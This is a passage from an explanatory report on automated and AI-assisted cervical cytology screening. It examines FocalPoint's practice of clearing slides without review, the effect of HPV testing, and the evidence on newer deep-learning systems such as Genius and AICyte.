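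Of the estimated £1.60 saved per woman with rapid review, £1.49 came from fewer repeat samples, HPV tests, colposcopies and treatments after slide reading. Some of this saving is a real benefit, since most women with cleared slides who had a colposcopy did not have CIN2+, but some of it comes from failing to treat disease. Many of these women were also non-routine patients, who might have had a colposcopy whatever the laboratory did with their slides.

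The researchers recommended repeating the analysis for routine samples only, but did not do so themselves. Clearing only routine slides would miss far fewer cases but also avoid fewer colposcopies.

They also costed the option of leaving quintiles 4 and 5 unread, and concluded that it was unlikely to be good value if the health service was willing to pay more than £2,500 per extra case. Those figures are hard to trust because they imply about 30 cases of CIN2+ per 1,000 women with quintile 5 slides, compared with about five in the ranking results. The ranking results alone are reason enough not to leave these slides unread.

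### Why the researchers kept the category open

Kitchener and colleagues called the "no further review" category very reliable but advised against guided reading in the same summary. The two judgments are compatible. Among routine samples from women aged 25 to 64, guided reading with FocalPoint missed 31 cases of CIN2+ that manual reading found. At most two were on cleared slides, and the rest were on slides that a person had viewed at least in part. Dropping guided reading but still clearing slides would have avoided most of these misses.

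It would also have given up most of the time saved. Clearing slides spares the laboratory about a fifth of its first readings, while guided reading made each first reading at least twice as fast. The researchers still thought that reducing the number of slides needing a full reading would improve efficiency and shorten the wait for results. In their summary, they write that this would hold even if laboratories kept some form of rapid review for quality control. In the full report, they add that rapid review did not seem to find many more lesions among the cleared slides.

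They also expected the category to become more useful as vaccinated women reached screening age. They predicted that HPV vaccination would reduce CIN2+ by 60% to 70%, and worried that cytoscreeners would become less vigilant as abnormal slides grew rarer. They suggested that with less disease to find, a laboratory might be able to clear a larger share of its slides. In such a population, the number of cases missed per 1,000 slides would probably fall, but the share of cases missed might not. If the machine cleared more slides, a woman with a lesion would be no safer and possibly less safe.

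The researchers recommended HPV testing and a three-year follow-up for women whose slides were cleared by FocalPoint and negative on manual reading. This would help find the cases that both methods had missed.

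## How laboratories used the category, and what HPV testing changed

American laboratories had been reporting slides without human review for years before the Manchester trial began. Titus (2006) interviewed some of the users for *How Pap test automation is playing out*, a report in the pathology magazine *CAP Today*. Kaiser Permanente's regional laboratory in northern California and Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston each archived about 20% of their slides unread. An unnamed laboratory would normally have cleared 23% or 24%, but excluding slides from high-risk women reduced this to about 18%.

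These rates are close to the 21.9% in Manchester. Titus also writes that many European laboratories cleared as many as 50% of their slides, but doesn't name them or say whether a person looked at the slides briefly first. Judging by the Manchester rankings, clearing half the slides would miss about 13% of CIN2+ cases, roughly four times the share missed at the normal setting.

Kaiser also gave women aged 30 or older an HPV test, which provided a second source of evidence about their risk that didn't depend on how the cells looked. A laboratory that cleared the same share of slides without HPV testing would have had less protection against the machine's mistakes.

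### No national count

Nobody appears to have published a national count of slides reported without a human reading, in the United States or elsewhere. The closest is a College of American Pathologists survey of 2010 practice, reported in *Trends in Cervical Cytology Screening and Reporting Practices* (Crothers, Darragh and colleagues, 2016). Of 582 laboratories, 188 (32%) used an imaging device to help read slides. The article does not report how many of them had FocalPoint or how many slides they cleared. Only 39% of the laboratories surveyed replied, so the 32% is uncertain.

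Large laboratories probably used the machines more than small ones. Elsheikh (2015) estimated that Americans had 65 million Pap tests a year, that 85% to 90% were liquid-based, and that 50% to 60% of those had guided reading. That is about 28 to 35 million tests. If FocalPoint had handled a tenth of them and cleared a fifth of the slides it handled, American laboratories would have archived 550,000 to 700,000 slides a year unread. The tenth is an assumption, so the true number could be much higher or lower.

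Billing records could in principle settle the question, because American laboratories have separate codes for slides screened only by machine. Aetna's *Cervical Cancer Screening and Diagnosis*, an insurer's coverage policy, lists them:

| Type of slide | Machine only | Machine and a person |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional smear | 88147 | 88148 |
| Liquid-based | 88174 | 88175 |
| Conventional smear, alternative screening code | G0147 | G0148 |
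| Liquid-based, alternative screening code | G0144 | G0145 |

There seems to be no published comparison of how often laboratories use each code. One American laboratory's test listing, DLO's *SurePath Imaging Pap reflex HPV mRNA E6/E7 (age <21)*, assigns code 88175 to all its imaged SurePath and ThinPrep tests. This may mean someone looks at every slide. But if laboratories choose codes by type of test rather than by slide, billing data can't show how many slides they cleared.

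The CDC also prepared a questionnaire, reproduced in omb.report's *Image-Assisted Cytology Workload Practices Survey*, asking laboratories how many cases they had screened with each imaging system in 2013. The CDC does not appear to have published the answers. The number of machines in use is also unclear. A 2018 recall, described in RecallCheck's *FDA Device Recall #Z-0081-2019*, covered 1,063 FocalPoint units, but that figure includes both the machines that rank slides and the microscopes used for guided reading.

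### Who had to look at a cleared slide

England was more cautious than the United States about leaving slides unread. After MAVARIC, the English screening program approved the "no further review" category, and LabMedica's *Automated cervical cancer screening technology identifies all clear samples* reported the decision. The rules still required a quick human check, so English laboratories skipped the first full reading but did not rely on the machine alone to clear slides.

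The two countries also monitored cleared slides differently. According to Crothers and colleagues, the American second reading covered only slides that the machine did not clear, so cleared slides had no routine recheck. Denton and colleagues required English laboratories to calculate the machine's sensitivity every year, using the same methods as for a human reader. A slide counted as a miss if the machine cleared it and the quick check then found an abnormality.

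Estimating the machine's sensitivity from a quick check of the slides it cleared gives too high a figure, because the quick check also misses abnormal slides. In Manchester, Kitchener and colleagues found 1,505 abnormal slides among those with a ranking, and FocalPoint had cleared 99 of them, a sensitivity of about 93%. Rapid review and repeat scans together identified at most 29 abnormal slides in the cleared group. From those checks alone, the laboratory would have calculated a sensitivity of about 98%.

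American workload rules made clearing slides less valuable once laboratories had guided reading. A slide that nobody reads does not count toward a cytotechnologist's daily limit. Clearing it saves one slide from that limit if she would otherwise have read it in full, but half a slide if she would have looked at only 10 selected fields. In the College's survey, 104 of 140 laboratories counted a slide with no full review as half a slide, but 30 counted it as one.

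In a presentation to the government's laboratory advisers, Gagnon (2012) reported that federal inspectors had also found some laboratories miscalculating workload and both guided systems having difficulty identifying inadequate slides and certain abnormal cells. An American laboratory that archived an almost empty slide unread had no quick check to catch the problem.

### The dispute over high-risk slides

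Some American users disagreed with the rule that kept high-risk slides off the machine. They told Titus that women at high risk should have the most sensitive method available, and that it made little sense to exclude them from a system laboratories had bought to improve detection. They also pointed out that the study supporting FocalPoint's use on SurePath slides had included high-risk cases. The label still excluded such cases, and users would discuss the subject only anonymously because they did not want a surprise visit from the FDA.

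According to one user, the FDA worried that a large number of high-risk slides would push other abnormal slides down the ranking. The user replied that a lower rank could not move a slide into the "no further review" category, because a slide that scores above the fixed threshold stays above it. That is right unless the threshold changes, and recalibrating on a higher-risk group could raise it.

Manchester's missed cases were concentrated in non-routine samples, which is a stronger reason for caution. This supports having a person read these women's slides, but not necessarily excluding the slides from machine screening. One American laboratory ran high-risk slides through FocalPoint and then read all of them by hand, so its readers had the machine's ranking but no slide was cleared without human review. This differed from the use the FDA had originally approved.

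### Why laboratories cleared slides, or didn't

The strongest reason to clear slides was a shortage of people to read them. Gene Pawlick, the Kaiser laboratory's medical director, called the category "a godsend." Years later, CPL's *Pap tests update* still cited a shrinking workforce as a reason for using FocalPoint and other imaging systems.

David Wilbur, who by 2006 directed cytopathology at Massachusetts General and had worked for FocalPoint's original maker, gave two more reasons: fewer false alarms, and a higher proportion of abnormal slides among those left to read, which may help readers stay alert. The effect on alertness is probably small. If 5% of slides are abnormal and the machine clears a fifth of the total, all of them normal, the proportion of abnormal slides among the rest rises only to 6.25%.

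Payment was a fairly weak incentive in the choice between machine-only screening and human review. A 2024–25 rate list from West Virginia's health department (DHHR) gives Medicare fees of $25.37 for a liquid-based slide screened only by machine and $26.61 for one that a person also reviews, so clearing a slide costs the laboratory $1.24 in fees. If a full manual reading takes five minutes, clearing the slide still saves money when a cytotechnologist costs more than about $15 an hour. If guided reading takes 1.64 minutes, as timed by stopwatch in Manchester, the break-even cost is about $45 an hour. Both fees are higher than the $20.26 for manual screening, so the larger incentive is to use a machine at all.

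Equipment costs also favored large laboratories. Palomar Medical Center in California had used the system since it was only a quality-control machine. Contracts with local health insurers then reduced the laboratory's volume from 35,000 to 38,000 Pap tests a year to 6,000 or 7,000. The laboratory already owned its machine, but William Tench, its associate director, told Titus that it could barely afford the annual maintenance contract.

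Liability was another concern. When a laboratory finds a high-grade lesion, federal rules require it to re-examine the woman's earlier negative slides. The reviewer may be the first person to look at a cleared slide, and knows there may be something to find. The laboratory could argue that it followed an FDA-approved label, but that defense would be weaker if it had cleared a high-risk slide. Titus does not report any lawsuit over a cleared slide, so it is unclear how courts would treat one.

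Fear of lawsuits may also help explain why so few usage figures exist. Wilbur wanted a large commercial laboratory to publish its results from a million slides read with the ThinPrep imager, but thought this unlikely. Even if the laboratory had read 98% correctly, lawyers would want to know which women were in the other 2%.

In England, Denton and colleagues made the laboratory's lead consultant for cervical cytology responsible for cleared slides, as for other negative slides that no consultant had seen. This made it clear who was accountable, but it also made one doctor responsible for decisions that depended on the manufacturer's calibration.

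Even staff who accepted the machine did not always trust it. In the Welsh evaluation, seven of the 14 people sent a questionnaire returned it, and most of those seven enjoyed using FocalPoint. But Nuttall heard that some staff spent so long on the quick check that it was almost another full reading. Their caution seems reasonable after 11 high-grade slides were found in the cleared group, but it used up some of the time the machine was supposed to save.

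### Information that nobody records

When a slide goes unread, laboratories lose more than the infections counted in the 1998 trial. In the American survey, 75.3% of laboratories reported whether each slide included cells from the cervical canal or the area next to it, where most precancers arise. Another 18.8% reported only when these cells were absent. Clinicians can use these reports to judge whether they sampled the right place. The first reader normally records whether the cells are present, so a cleared slide lacks this record unless the machine supplies it.

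Nuttall compared the machine's answers with manual ones and considered them good enough to replace a person. They agreed on 220 of 282 samples:

| | Machine found the cells | Machine did not |
|---|---:|---:|
| Person found the cells | 184 | 33 |
| Person did not | 29 | 36 |

Nuttall gives a kappa of 0.78, but that is the raw proportion of agreement (220/282), not corrected for chance. Because most slides contain these cells, chance alone would produce agreement on about 64% of samples. Kappa is therefore (0.78 − 0.64)/(1 − 0.64), or about 0.39, which is only modest agreement. The machine did not detect these cells on 33 of the 217 slides where a person saw them, and nobody established which was right.

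### How HPV testing took over the job

In primary HPV screening, the laboratory first tests the sample for high-risk types of HPV. If the test is negative, nobody examines the cells. If it is positive, a cytoscreener reads a slide to help decide whether the woman needs colposcopy. All four UK screening programs now work this way, according to *Digital cytology in cervical screening* (2026), a position paper from the IBMS, Britain's professional body for biomedical scientists.

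HPV testing also rules women out without anyone looking at their cells, and it removes far more work than FocalPoint did. The position paper cites a modeled English workload of 479,125 slides a year, based on HPV testing in 2023–24. In 2008–9, when laboratories read cells from every woman screened, England screened 3.6 million women. At the Manchester rate, FocalPoint would have cleared about 790,000 slides that year. With HPV testing, about 3.1 million fewer women a year need a cell reading, though differences in attendance account for some of the gap.

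The evidence for ruling women out this way is also stronger. England's *Cervical screening guidance for laboratories providing HPV testing and cytology services* explains that HPV testing is more sensitive for underlying disease than cytology and reduces the risk of developing cervical cancer. Cancer probably takes at least 10 years to develop after infection, so women without the virus can be tested less often. Because an HPV test looks for the virus, it can also be positive when a woman's slide has too few abnormal cells for FocalPoint or a human reader to detect.

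The English rules did not allow FocalPoint to clear samples from pilots of primary HPV screening, because nobody had evaluated it for that use. The program had validated it only for SurePath slides, and *Reviewing historic SurePath slides* notes that English screening staff have had no routine exposure to these since at least 2019. Either the move to primary HPV screening or the loss of SurePath slides from routine work would have left little use for the machine. FocalPoint was still in use in early 2018, according to Nuttall, but Public Health England's *Cervical screening* (2013) was later withdrawn because the program no longer used it.

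The loss of experience with SurePath makes old results harder to investigate. When staff re-examine a SurePath slide from a woman who has developed cervical cancer, they must warn her that they no longer routinely read such slides, and state that their report is not reliable for legal purposes. This would apply to a slide that FocalPoint had cleared as well as to one that a person had read as negative.

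### Clearing slides from HPV-positive women

HPV testing has not solved the staff shortage. A 2024 survey found 60 vacancies among 426 cytology-related posts in England, Scotland and Wales, and British bodies are debating whether digital cytology could help. A laboratory might still want a machine to clear some HPV-positive slides, but disease is much more common in this group, so clearing the same share of slides would leave many more slides with disease unread.

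Suppose a machine clears 21.9% of slides and misses 3.1% of CIN2+ cases, as FocalPoint did in Manchester. Here are the results for two groups of 10,000 women, one in which 1.5% have CIN2+ and one in which 15% do:

| | 1.5% have CIN2+ | 15% have CIN2+ |
|---|---:|---:|
| CIN2+ cases | 150 | 1,500 |
| Slides cleared | 2,190 | 2,190 |
| CIN2+ cases among cleared slides | about 5 | about 47 |
| Cleared slides for each missed case | 471 | 47 |
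| Negative predictive value | 99.8% | 97.9% |

The ranking detects disease equally well in both groups, sending 96.9% of cases in each to a person for review. But a woman with a cleared slide is ten times as likely to have CIN2+ if she is in the higher-risk group.

Testing for HPV first does not make the machine miss more disease across a screening program, but it greatly reduces the number of readings saved. Suppose a program screens 10,000 women, 150 of whom have CIN2+, and HPV testing selects 1,000 women, including all 150. Without HPV testing, clearing 21.9% of all slides would miss about five cases and save 2,190 readings. With HPV testing first, clearing 21.9% of the 1,000 HPV-positive slides would miss the same five cases but save only 219 readings.

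Recalling HPV-positive women early would not justify sending more women with CIN2+ home without colposcopy. Early recall might reduce the harm of a missed case, but it would already cover HPV-positive women whose slides a person reads as negative.

A real machine might not perform as it does in this example. Many HPV-positive women have low-grade changes, and FocalPoint cleared only 7.9% of low-grade slides in Manchester, so at the old threshold it would probably clear fewer than 21.9% of HPV-positive slides. If a laboratory recalibrated the machine to clear the usual share of slides, the threshold would rise and more slides with disease could score below it. A laboratory would need to choose a new threshold based on how many cases the machine missed among HPV-positive women.

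There is very little evidence about how FocalPoint ranks such slides. Nuttall compared its rankings with HPV results from women who had recently been treated for CIN. About 60% of the HPV-positive samples were in quintile 5 or the "no further review" category. As in Geneva, a low score did little to rule out HPV. Nuttall thought FocalPoint could still be useful after a positive HPV test if its software were adapted to the higher level of disease.

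### Whether FocalPoint is still available

There is more evidence that FocalPoint is still supported than that new machines are being sold. The FDA entries in *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated* show that the agency approved alternative image-capture and focus boards for new and refurbished machines in November 2021. It accepted notice of another manufacturing change in July 2022, the last supplement listed in FDA's record of the original approval. *BD FocalPoint Slide Profiler Refurbished*, an entry in the American device database AccessGUDID, lists a refurbished machine as in commercial distribution, and BD still promotes the guided system in *Cervical Cytology Instruments*, an undated European product page.

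Waters, an American maker of laboratory instruments, has acquired the business from BD. The Waters transaction summary is dated February 9, 2026. BD remains the legal manufacturer until the regulatory transfers are complete. No public notice appears to have ended sales or support, but these records do not show that anyone still builds new machines.

At least one laboratory has replaced FocalPoint with a product that Waters also distributes. Techcyte's *Karlsruhe laboratory completes transition from BD FocalPoint to a digital, AI-assisted workflow* (2026) reports that Cytolab, in Germany, has used Techcyte's SureView for routine screening since January 2026. SureView selects and labels images from scanned slides, and a cytologist assesses every case before reporting it. In the United States, SureView is available only for research.

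## Deep-learning successors: Genius and AICyte

Most newer systems, like SureView, require a person to review every case. They use deep learning, in which software learns from labeled images which patterns mark an abnormal cell. For AutoPap, engineers chose the measurements, such as the area and texture of each nucleus. The best-documented new system is Hologic's Genius, which the FDA authorized in January 2024. As with Hologic's older ThinPrep imager, a person must still review every slide. AICyte also shows suspicious cells to a person, but it labels cases below a cut-off "not needed for review". Researchers have tested it with half of all cases below the cut-off, twice the maximum allowed for FocalPoint in the United States.

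### What a Genius reader sees

According to FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, Genius scans the whole circle of cells on a ThinPrep slide. The image has more than six billion pixels and shows between 5,000 and 100,000 cells. A convolutional neural network, a type of deep-learning program suited to images, picks out the cells and clusters most useful for grading the slide. The reader sees them in a gallery of five rows of six, beside the whole-slide image, and can call up six more in each row, for a total of 60.

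If the software finds abnormal cells, it puts them in the first four rows, grouped by grade. Cells that help show whether the clinician sampled the right place come next. The last row is for infections. The software also counts the squamous cells, which helps the reader decide whether the sample is adequate.

The reviewer must look at the entire gallery of cells selected by Genius before reporting a result, and can zoom in elsewhere on the slide. If she is still uncertain, she examines the glass slide under a microscope. Genius therefore clears no slides, but it largely determines which cells get a close look. If a slide has 50,000 cells and the few abnormal ones are missing from the gallery, she may well report it as negative.

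Hologic tested for such location errors with 37 slides, 30 of them abnormal. It scanned each slide nine times, and three cytotechnologists examined every gallery. They saw at least one abnormal image in all 810 readings of the abnormal slides. The median number of abnormal images was 18 for HSIL slides and six for ASCUS slides, and some ASCUS galleries had two. Because the 810 readings came from only 30 slides, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%.

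### The study of 1,994 slides

Four American laboratories took part in Hologic's main study. At each one, three teams of a cytologist and a pathologist read about 500 slides three times: by hand, with the ThinPrep imager and with Genius. They waited at least 14 days between methods.

A separate panel judged every slide, including those that all the readers had called normal. The panel examined only cells, not tissue, but its review was more complete than those in the 1998 AutoPap trial, which checked only disagreements, and the ThinPrep approval study, which checked just 5% of the slides that were normal on both readings.

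| Threshold | Manual sensitivity | ThinPrep imager sensitivity | Genius sensitivity | Manual specificity | Genius specificity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ASCUS+ | 90.1% | 91.6% | 91.7% | 92.2% | 91.0% |
| LSIL+ | 84.7% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 94.1% | 91.7% |
| HSIL+ | 74.0% | 77.9% | 81.5% | 97.2% | 94.8% |

Genius's gains over manual reading at LSIL+ and HSIL+ were statistically significant, and so were its losses of specificity at all three thresholds. The teams always used Genius last, so any benefit from practice or from remembering the slides would have favored it. More than a third of the slides were abnormal, a far higher proportion than in ordinary screening.

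The gain at HSIL+ came almost entirely from one laboratory:

| Laboratory | Manual sensitivity, HSIL+ | Genius sensitivity, HSIL+ | Extra correct readings with Genius |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 74.5% | 79.4% | 12 |
| 2 | 87.4% | 77.5% | −23 |
| 3 | 54.4% | 83.8% | 60 |
| 4 | 78.3% | 86.7% | 15 |

Without laboratory 3, sensitivity would have been 80.1% with manual reading and 80.7% with Genius. As in the ThinPrep approval study, the laboratory with the weakest manual reading gained the most. Laboratory 2 had the best manual readers and lost 10 percentage points with Genius, a drop too large to attribute to chance. Laboratories that already read slides well therefore can't assume that Genius will help.

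### High-grade slides called negative

A reader can misclassify an HSIL+ slide by giving it a lower abnormal grade or by calling it negative. Calling it negative is much closer to what happens when a machine wrongly clears a slide, and Genius did not reduce that error. Readers called HSIL+ slides negative in 27 of 858 readings with Genius (3.1%) and 24 by hand (2.8%). So the gain at HSIL+ came from better grading of slides that readers already recognized as abnormal. Better grading still matters because a higher grade can get a woman to colposcopy sooner.

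Genius did reduce this error for milder abnormalities. Readers called LSIL slides negative in 11 of 579 readings with Genius, compared with 31 by hand. For ASC-H, a grade for atypical cells that might be high-grade, they did so in 19 of 210 readings with Genius, compared with 30 by hand.

The two methods rarely missed the same high-grade slide. In 762 readings of HSIL slides, each method produced 23 negatives, but only one slide was negative when the same team read it both ways. In the other 22 Genius misses, the team found something abnormal under the microscope. Determining whether Genius left out the abnormal cells or the readers dismissed them would require re-examining the galleries, as the Manchester researchers did with their selected fields.

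False alarms also increased with Genius. Readers gave normal slides a high-grade or cancer result in 32 of 3,753 readings with Genius, compared with 12 by hand. That is about 85 such false alarms for every 10,000 women with normal slides, instead of 32.

Accuracy still depended heavily on the reader. Two cytologists at laboratory 2 used Genius on the same slides. At ASCUS+, one had a sensitivity of 98.0% and a specificity of 72.6%, while the other had 85.5% and 95.5%. The software chose the same cells for both, but they disagreed about how suspicious a cell had to look to be called abnormal.

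Readers using Genius also reported infections more often, in 1,035 of 5,880 readings, compared with 721 by hand and 686 with the ThinPrep imager. Nobody checked whether these reports were right, but the gallery has a row reserved for infections, which probably makes them harder to overlook. Readers also recognized unsatisfactory slides more often with Genius, in 72 of 102 readings compared with 59 by hand. Both older guided systems had been weak on such slides.

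### Speed, and two hospital checks

The 12 cytologists' median times with Genius ranged from 46 to 148 seconds per slide. The FDA counts each Genius case as half a slide, so one person may read up to 200 cases a day. Faster cytologists in the study were no less accurate than slower ones. However, 12 people are too few to establish whether speed affects accuracy, and a comparison between people can't show how hurrying affects one person's accuracy.

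Hospital readers were slower. In *Papanicolaou test interpretation utilizing the Hologic Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, by Doxtader, Ooms and colleagues, three cytologists read 596 Pap tests, averaging 194.5 seconds per test with Genius and 485 seconds manually. At the Genius pace, 200 slides would take almost 11 hours. Both methods agreed with the original result in 97% of cases. Genius had higher sensitivity for high-grade disease (100% versus 86%) but lower specificity (93% versus 98%), the same trade-off as in Hologic's study.

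In *Assessment of the efficacy and accuracy of cervical cytology screening*, Elishaev and Zhao tested Genius on 890 earlier Pap tests, using tissue results as the standard for the abnormal ones. Sensitivity for ASCUS+ was close to 100%. They concluded that Genius worked as a "stand-alone system", but the American authorization covers it only as an aid to a human reader. Because the tissue samples followed abnormal Pap results, the study provides little evidence about disease that the original readers missed.

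### AICyte and the women behind its specificity

Zhao (2024), in *Assessment of Efficacy and Accuracy of Cervical Cytology Screening With Artificial Intelligence*, tested AICyte on 32,451 ThinPrep cases. Two pathologists first reviewed the cells it selected, averaging 22 seconds per case, compared with an estimated 180 for manual reading. Their average fell from 55 seconds in the first 3,000 cases to 13 in the last 6,000.

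AICyte then ran alone, with the cut-off set to clear half the cases. Its sensitivity for CIN2+ was 99.30% and its specificity was 9.87%. Zhao describes the cut-off as unique to AICyte, although FocalPoint had offered one since 1998.

A specificity of 9.87% can't apply to all 32,451 women. Most of them would not have had CIN2+, so a machine that cleared half of all the women would clear about half of those without disease, a specificity near 50%. The original human readings had a specificity of only 6.77% in the same calculation, compared with 96.8% for manual reading in Manchester. About 93% of the women counted as free of CIN2+ must therefore have had an abnormal Pap result. The calculation almost certainly covers only women with tissue results, most of whom had a biopsy because their slide looked abnormal.

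Suppose, for example, that 10,000 women are screened, 600 have abnormal slides, and only those 600 have biopsies. The biopsies find CIN2+ in 100 women and rule it out in the other 500. The machine clears 4,950 normal slides and 50 abnormal ones, all from women without CIN2+. That is half of all slides, but its specificity among the women with biopsies is only 50 out of 500, or 10%.

So the 9.87% greatly understates how many healthy women AICyte would clear. The 99.30% probably overstates how well it finds disease. Human readers had already called 97.89% of the CIN2+ cases abnormal, and women whose slides they called normal would seldom have had a biopsy. A case that both AICyte and a human reader missed would therefore usually not be counted.

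The number of cases also seems to have been small. The percentages fit a group of 142 women with CIN2+, of whom AICyte cleared one and the original readers missed three, but they also fit a larger group with similar proportions. If AICyte cleared one of 142, the true share of CIN2+ cases it clears could be almost 4%. In Manchester, FocalPoint cleared a similar share of CIN2+ cases in routine samples, two of 222, but it archived only about 22% of the slides. AICyte may therefore rank slides much better than FocalPoint, although the studies are too different to be sure.

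Zhao also reports that AICyte missed no HSIL or squamous cell carcinoma. This presumably refers to slide grades, since at a sensitivity of 99.30% AICyte must have cleared at least one woman with CIN2+ on tissue.

### A larger test on past cases

*AICyte‐alone capabilities as an independent screener for triaging cervical cytology* (2024) used the same cut-off on 163,848 cases from four Chinese hospital systems, this time mainly with the original human reading as the standard. AICyte cleared 49 of the slides that people had graded LSIL or worse, about 1.1%. Clearing a random half of all slides would have included nearly 2,300 of them, so AICyte's ranking is clearly much better than chance.

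It did less well with milder abnormalities. Of the cleared slides, 98.80% had originally been negative. Since AICyte cleared about 82,000, that leaves roughly 980 with some abnormality, or 9% of all the abnormal slides. (The study gives this result for ASC-H or worse, but the numbers make sense only if they include every abnormal grade.)

Of the 49 women with LSIL or worse, 18 had negative tissue results, eight had CIN1 and 23 had no tissue result. None of the 26 women with results had CIN2+, which is reassuring. But the study does not show how many women had CIN2+ among the other 23, the roughly 930 with milder abnormalities, and the 81,000 whose slides both AICyte and a person classified as normal.

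All of these women had already received a human result, so the study could not test AICyte in daily use. A laboratory would need to know how to handle failed scans, whether the cut-off still worked after a change of stain, and whether "50%" means a fixed score or a fixed share of cases. If it means a fixed share, AICyte would have to clear some abnormal slides in any group where more than half are abnormal.

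The researchers suggest AICyte for practices without cytotechnologists. These practices have the most to gain, but they may have nobody to do the quick checks that English laboratories required for FocalPoint.

### A quick look at every slide in Hubei

In the largest program to use deep learning, people still checked the slides that the software classified as normal. *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening* (Bao, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes the screening of about 700,000 women in Hubei, China, in 2017 and 2018. Technicians rapidly reviewed the normal slides, and cytologists fully read a random 10% of them and all the abnormal slides.

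The software, Landing CytoScanner, scores each cell from 0 to 1 and combines the scores into one for the slide:

S = Σ e^(−m) S_m / Σ e^(−m)

Here S_m is the score of cell number *m*. If the cells are numbered from the most suspicious down, as seems likely, the first cell's score has a weight of 63%, the second's 23% and the third's 9%. If one cell scores 0.9 and all the others score 0.1, the slide scores about 0.61, above the 0.5 line for an abnormal slide. This weighting helps the software find slides with very few abnormal cells, but a single misjudged cell can also send a normal slide for review.

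The cytologists agreed that 63,233 (99.1%) of the 63,811 slides they read that had been classified as normal were negative. They graded 65 as LSIL or ASC-H and none as HSIL. Biopsies confirmed 1,088 cases of CIN2+ in women whose slides were read both manually and with AI assistance. The AI-assisted reading was normal in one of these cases and the manual reading in 23.

That comparison favors the software, because cytologists read every slide it classified as abnormal but only a tenth of those it classified as normal. If they had read all the normal ones, they might have found about ten cases among them instead of one. Ten would still be fewer than 23, but neither number includes women with disease whose slides looked normal under both methods. Staff at the manufacturer's laboratory also did both kinds of reading, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

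Bao and colleagues compare their handling of normal slides to FocalPoint's "no further review" category. They acknowledge that their result conflicts with MAVARIC's finding that automation reduced sensitivity, and suggest that differences in the women, the quality of manual reading and the software could explain the conflict. They also mention the worry that automatic selection of fields may miss abnormal cells at the edge of a field, and say their software can identify such cells by joining image patches that show parts of the same cell.

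### Software that reads alone

In Japan, *Clinical-grade autonomous cytopathology through whole-slide edge tomography* (Nitta, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that photographs each slide at up to 40 depths, classifies the cells it detects and counts the abnormal ones. On 1,124 slides from four centers, the area under the curve for HSIL+ ranged from 0.89 to 0.97. The area under the curve is the probability that the system ranks a randomly chosen high-grade slide above a randomly chosen lower-grade or normal one.

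A high area under the curve means that the ranking is good overall, but a laboratory that wants to clear slides needs to know how many high-grade slides rank near the bottom. Two systems with the same area under the curve could differ greatly in that number. Nitta and colleagues call their system autonomous but don't evaluate a cut-off for leaving slides unread. They also write that all existing AI tools rely on human oversight, but FocalPoint is an exception if its older software counts as AI.

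Their work also shows that a change of population can affect the software's performance. An early version confused LSIL cells with navicular cells, which are harmless but look similar. The researchers added a category for navicular cells, and performance improved most at a center that screened younger women, who have more of these cells.

In China, *Deep learning enabled liquid-based cytology model for cervical precancer and cancer detection* (2025) compared software alone with senior cytopathologists in community screening. Their sensitivity was similar (87.8% for the software, 85.4% for the doctors), but the software's specificity was lower (83.1% against 90.1%). A laboratory that archived every slide this software classified as negative would avoid most of its manual readings, but would miss about 12% of the disease. To clear only the safest slides, the software would need a more cautious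 threshold than it needs to match a good reader.

Differences between laboratories also remain a problem. Jiang, Jin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Generalizable Cervical Cancer Screening via Large-scale Pretraining and Test-Time Adaptation* that accuracy can fall sharply when staining, preparation or the women screened differ from the training data. They collected 127,471 slides from 48 centers and built a system that adjusts itself to new slides before classifying them. In three prospective groups, the system's area under the curve ranged from 0.924 to 0.986.

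This adjustment serves much the same purpose as recalibrating FocalPoint and could carry a similar risk if the software treated a rise in disease as a harmless change in the slides. By contrast, the FDA authorized a locked version of Genius that does not keep learning from a laboratory's cases.

*Artificial Intelligence in Cervical Cytology* (Stanek-Widera, Borowczak and colleagues, 2026) describes software by Wentzensen and colleagues for women who have tested positive for HPV. The software reads slides stained for two proteins linked to precancer. It detected 88.1% of CIN3+ cases and would have sent 41.9% of the women to colposcopy, while ordinary cytology would have sent 60.1%. Using the software alone would spare many women the procedure, but about one in eight with CIN3+ would not be referred at that visit.

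Stanek-Widera and colleagues mention FocalPoint's "no further review" category in their survey of commercial systems. They conclude that AI should assist rather than replace human experts, because much of the evidence comes from past cases or from groups with unusually high rates of disease. One author owns a company that sells such software.

### Randomized comparisons of assisted reading

In a randomized crossover trial published in 2026, Xue and colleagues had four cytopathologists with one to three years of experience read slides from 1,920 women. Each slide was read once with deep-learning assistance and once by microscope, in random order, four weeks apart.

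| | Microscope | With assistance | Software alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity | 71.3% | 85.7% | 91.8% |
| Specificity | 85.1% | 86.5% | 84.0% |

Median reading time fell from 175 seconds to about 30, and sensitivity rose by 14.3 percentage points (confidence interval 7.6 to 21.1). The readers were inexperienced, so they had more room to improve than experts would.

The results for software alone come from ReachMD's *Deep Learning Assistance Versus Manual Reading in Cervical Cytopathology* (2026), which also reports that the software missed no HSIL+ cases. The software alone was about six percentage points more sensitive than the readers who used it, so they must have overruled it on some slides where it was right. They also corrected some of its false alarms. The reference standard was the consensus of senior cytopathologists, without tissue results.

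How people use the software also matters. Xue (2025), in *Deep Learning-Assisted System Improves Practical Effects in Cervical Cytopathology Diagnosis*, compared four ways of reading in a study of 108 cytopathologists and 1,620 slides:

| Mode | Sensitivity | Specificity | Median time per slide |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No assistance | 66.2% | 72.5% | 200 seconds |
| Second | 86.4% | 85.7% | 235 seconds |
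| Concurrent | 83.5% | 83.3% | 53 seconds |
| Triage | 82.9% | 94.8% | 130 seconds |

In studies of this kind, "second" usually means that readers consult the software after their own reading, "concurrent" means that they see its results as they read, and "triage" means that the software sorts the slides first. If those meanings apply here, the high specificity of triage fits the drop in false alarms that Wilbur described with FocalPoint. Triage also had slightly lower sensitivity than the other two assisted modes. The readers preferred concurrent reading, which was the fastest.

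American developers are still mainly testing systems in which a person reads every case. A trial record on Syfrah (2025) describes a planned study of SureView that will compare AI-assisted reading with ordinary practice on 4,596 slides, to show that assisted reading is no worse at LSIL+.

### The British debate

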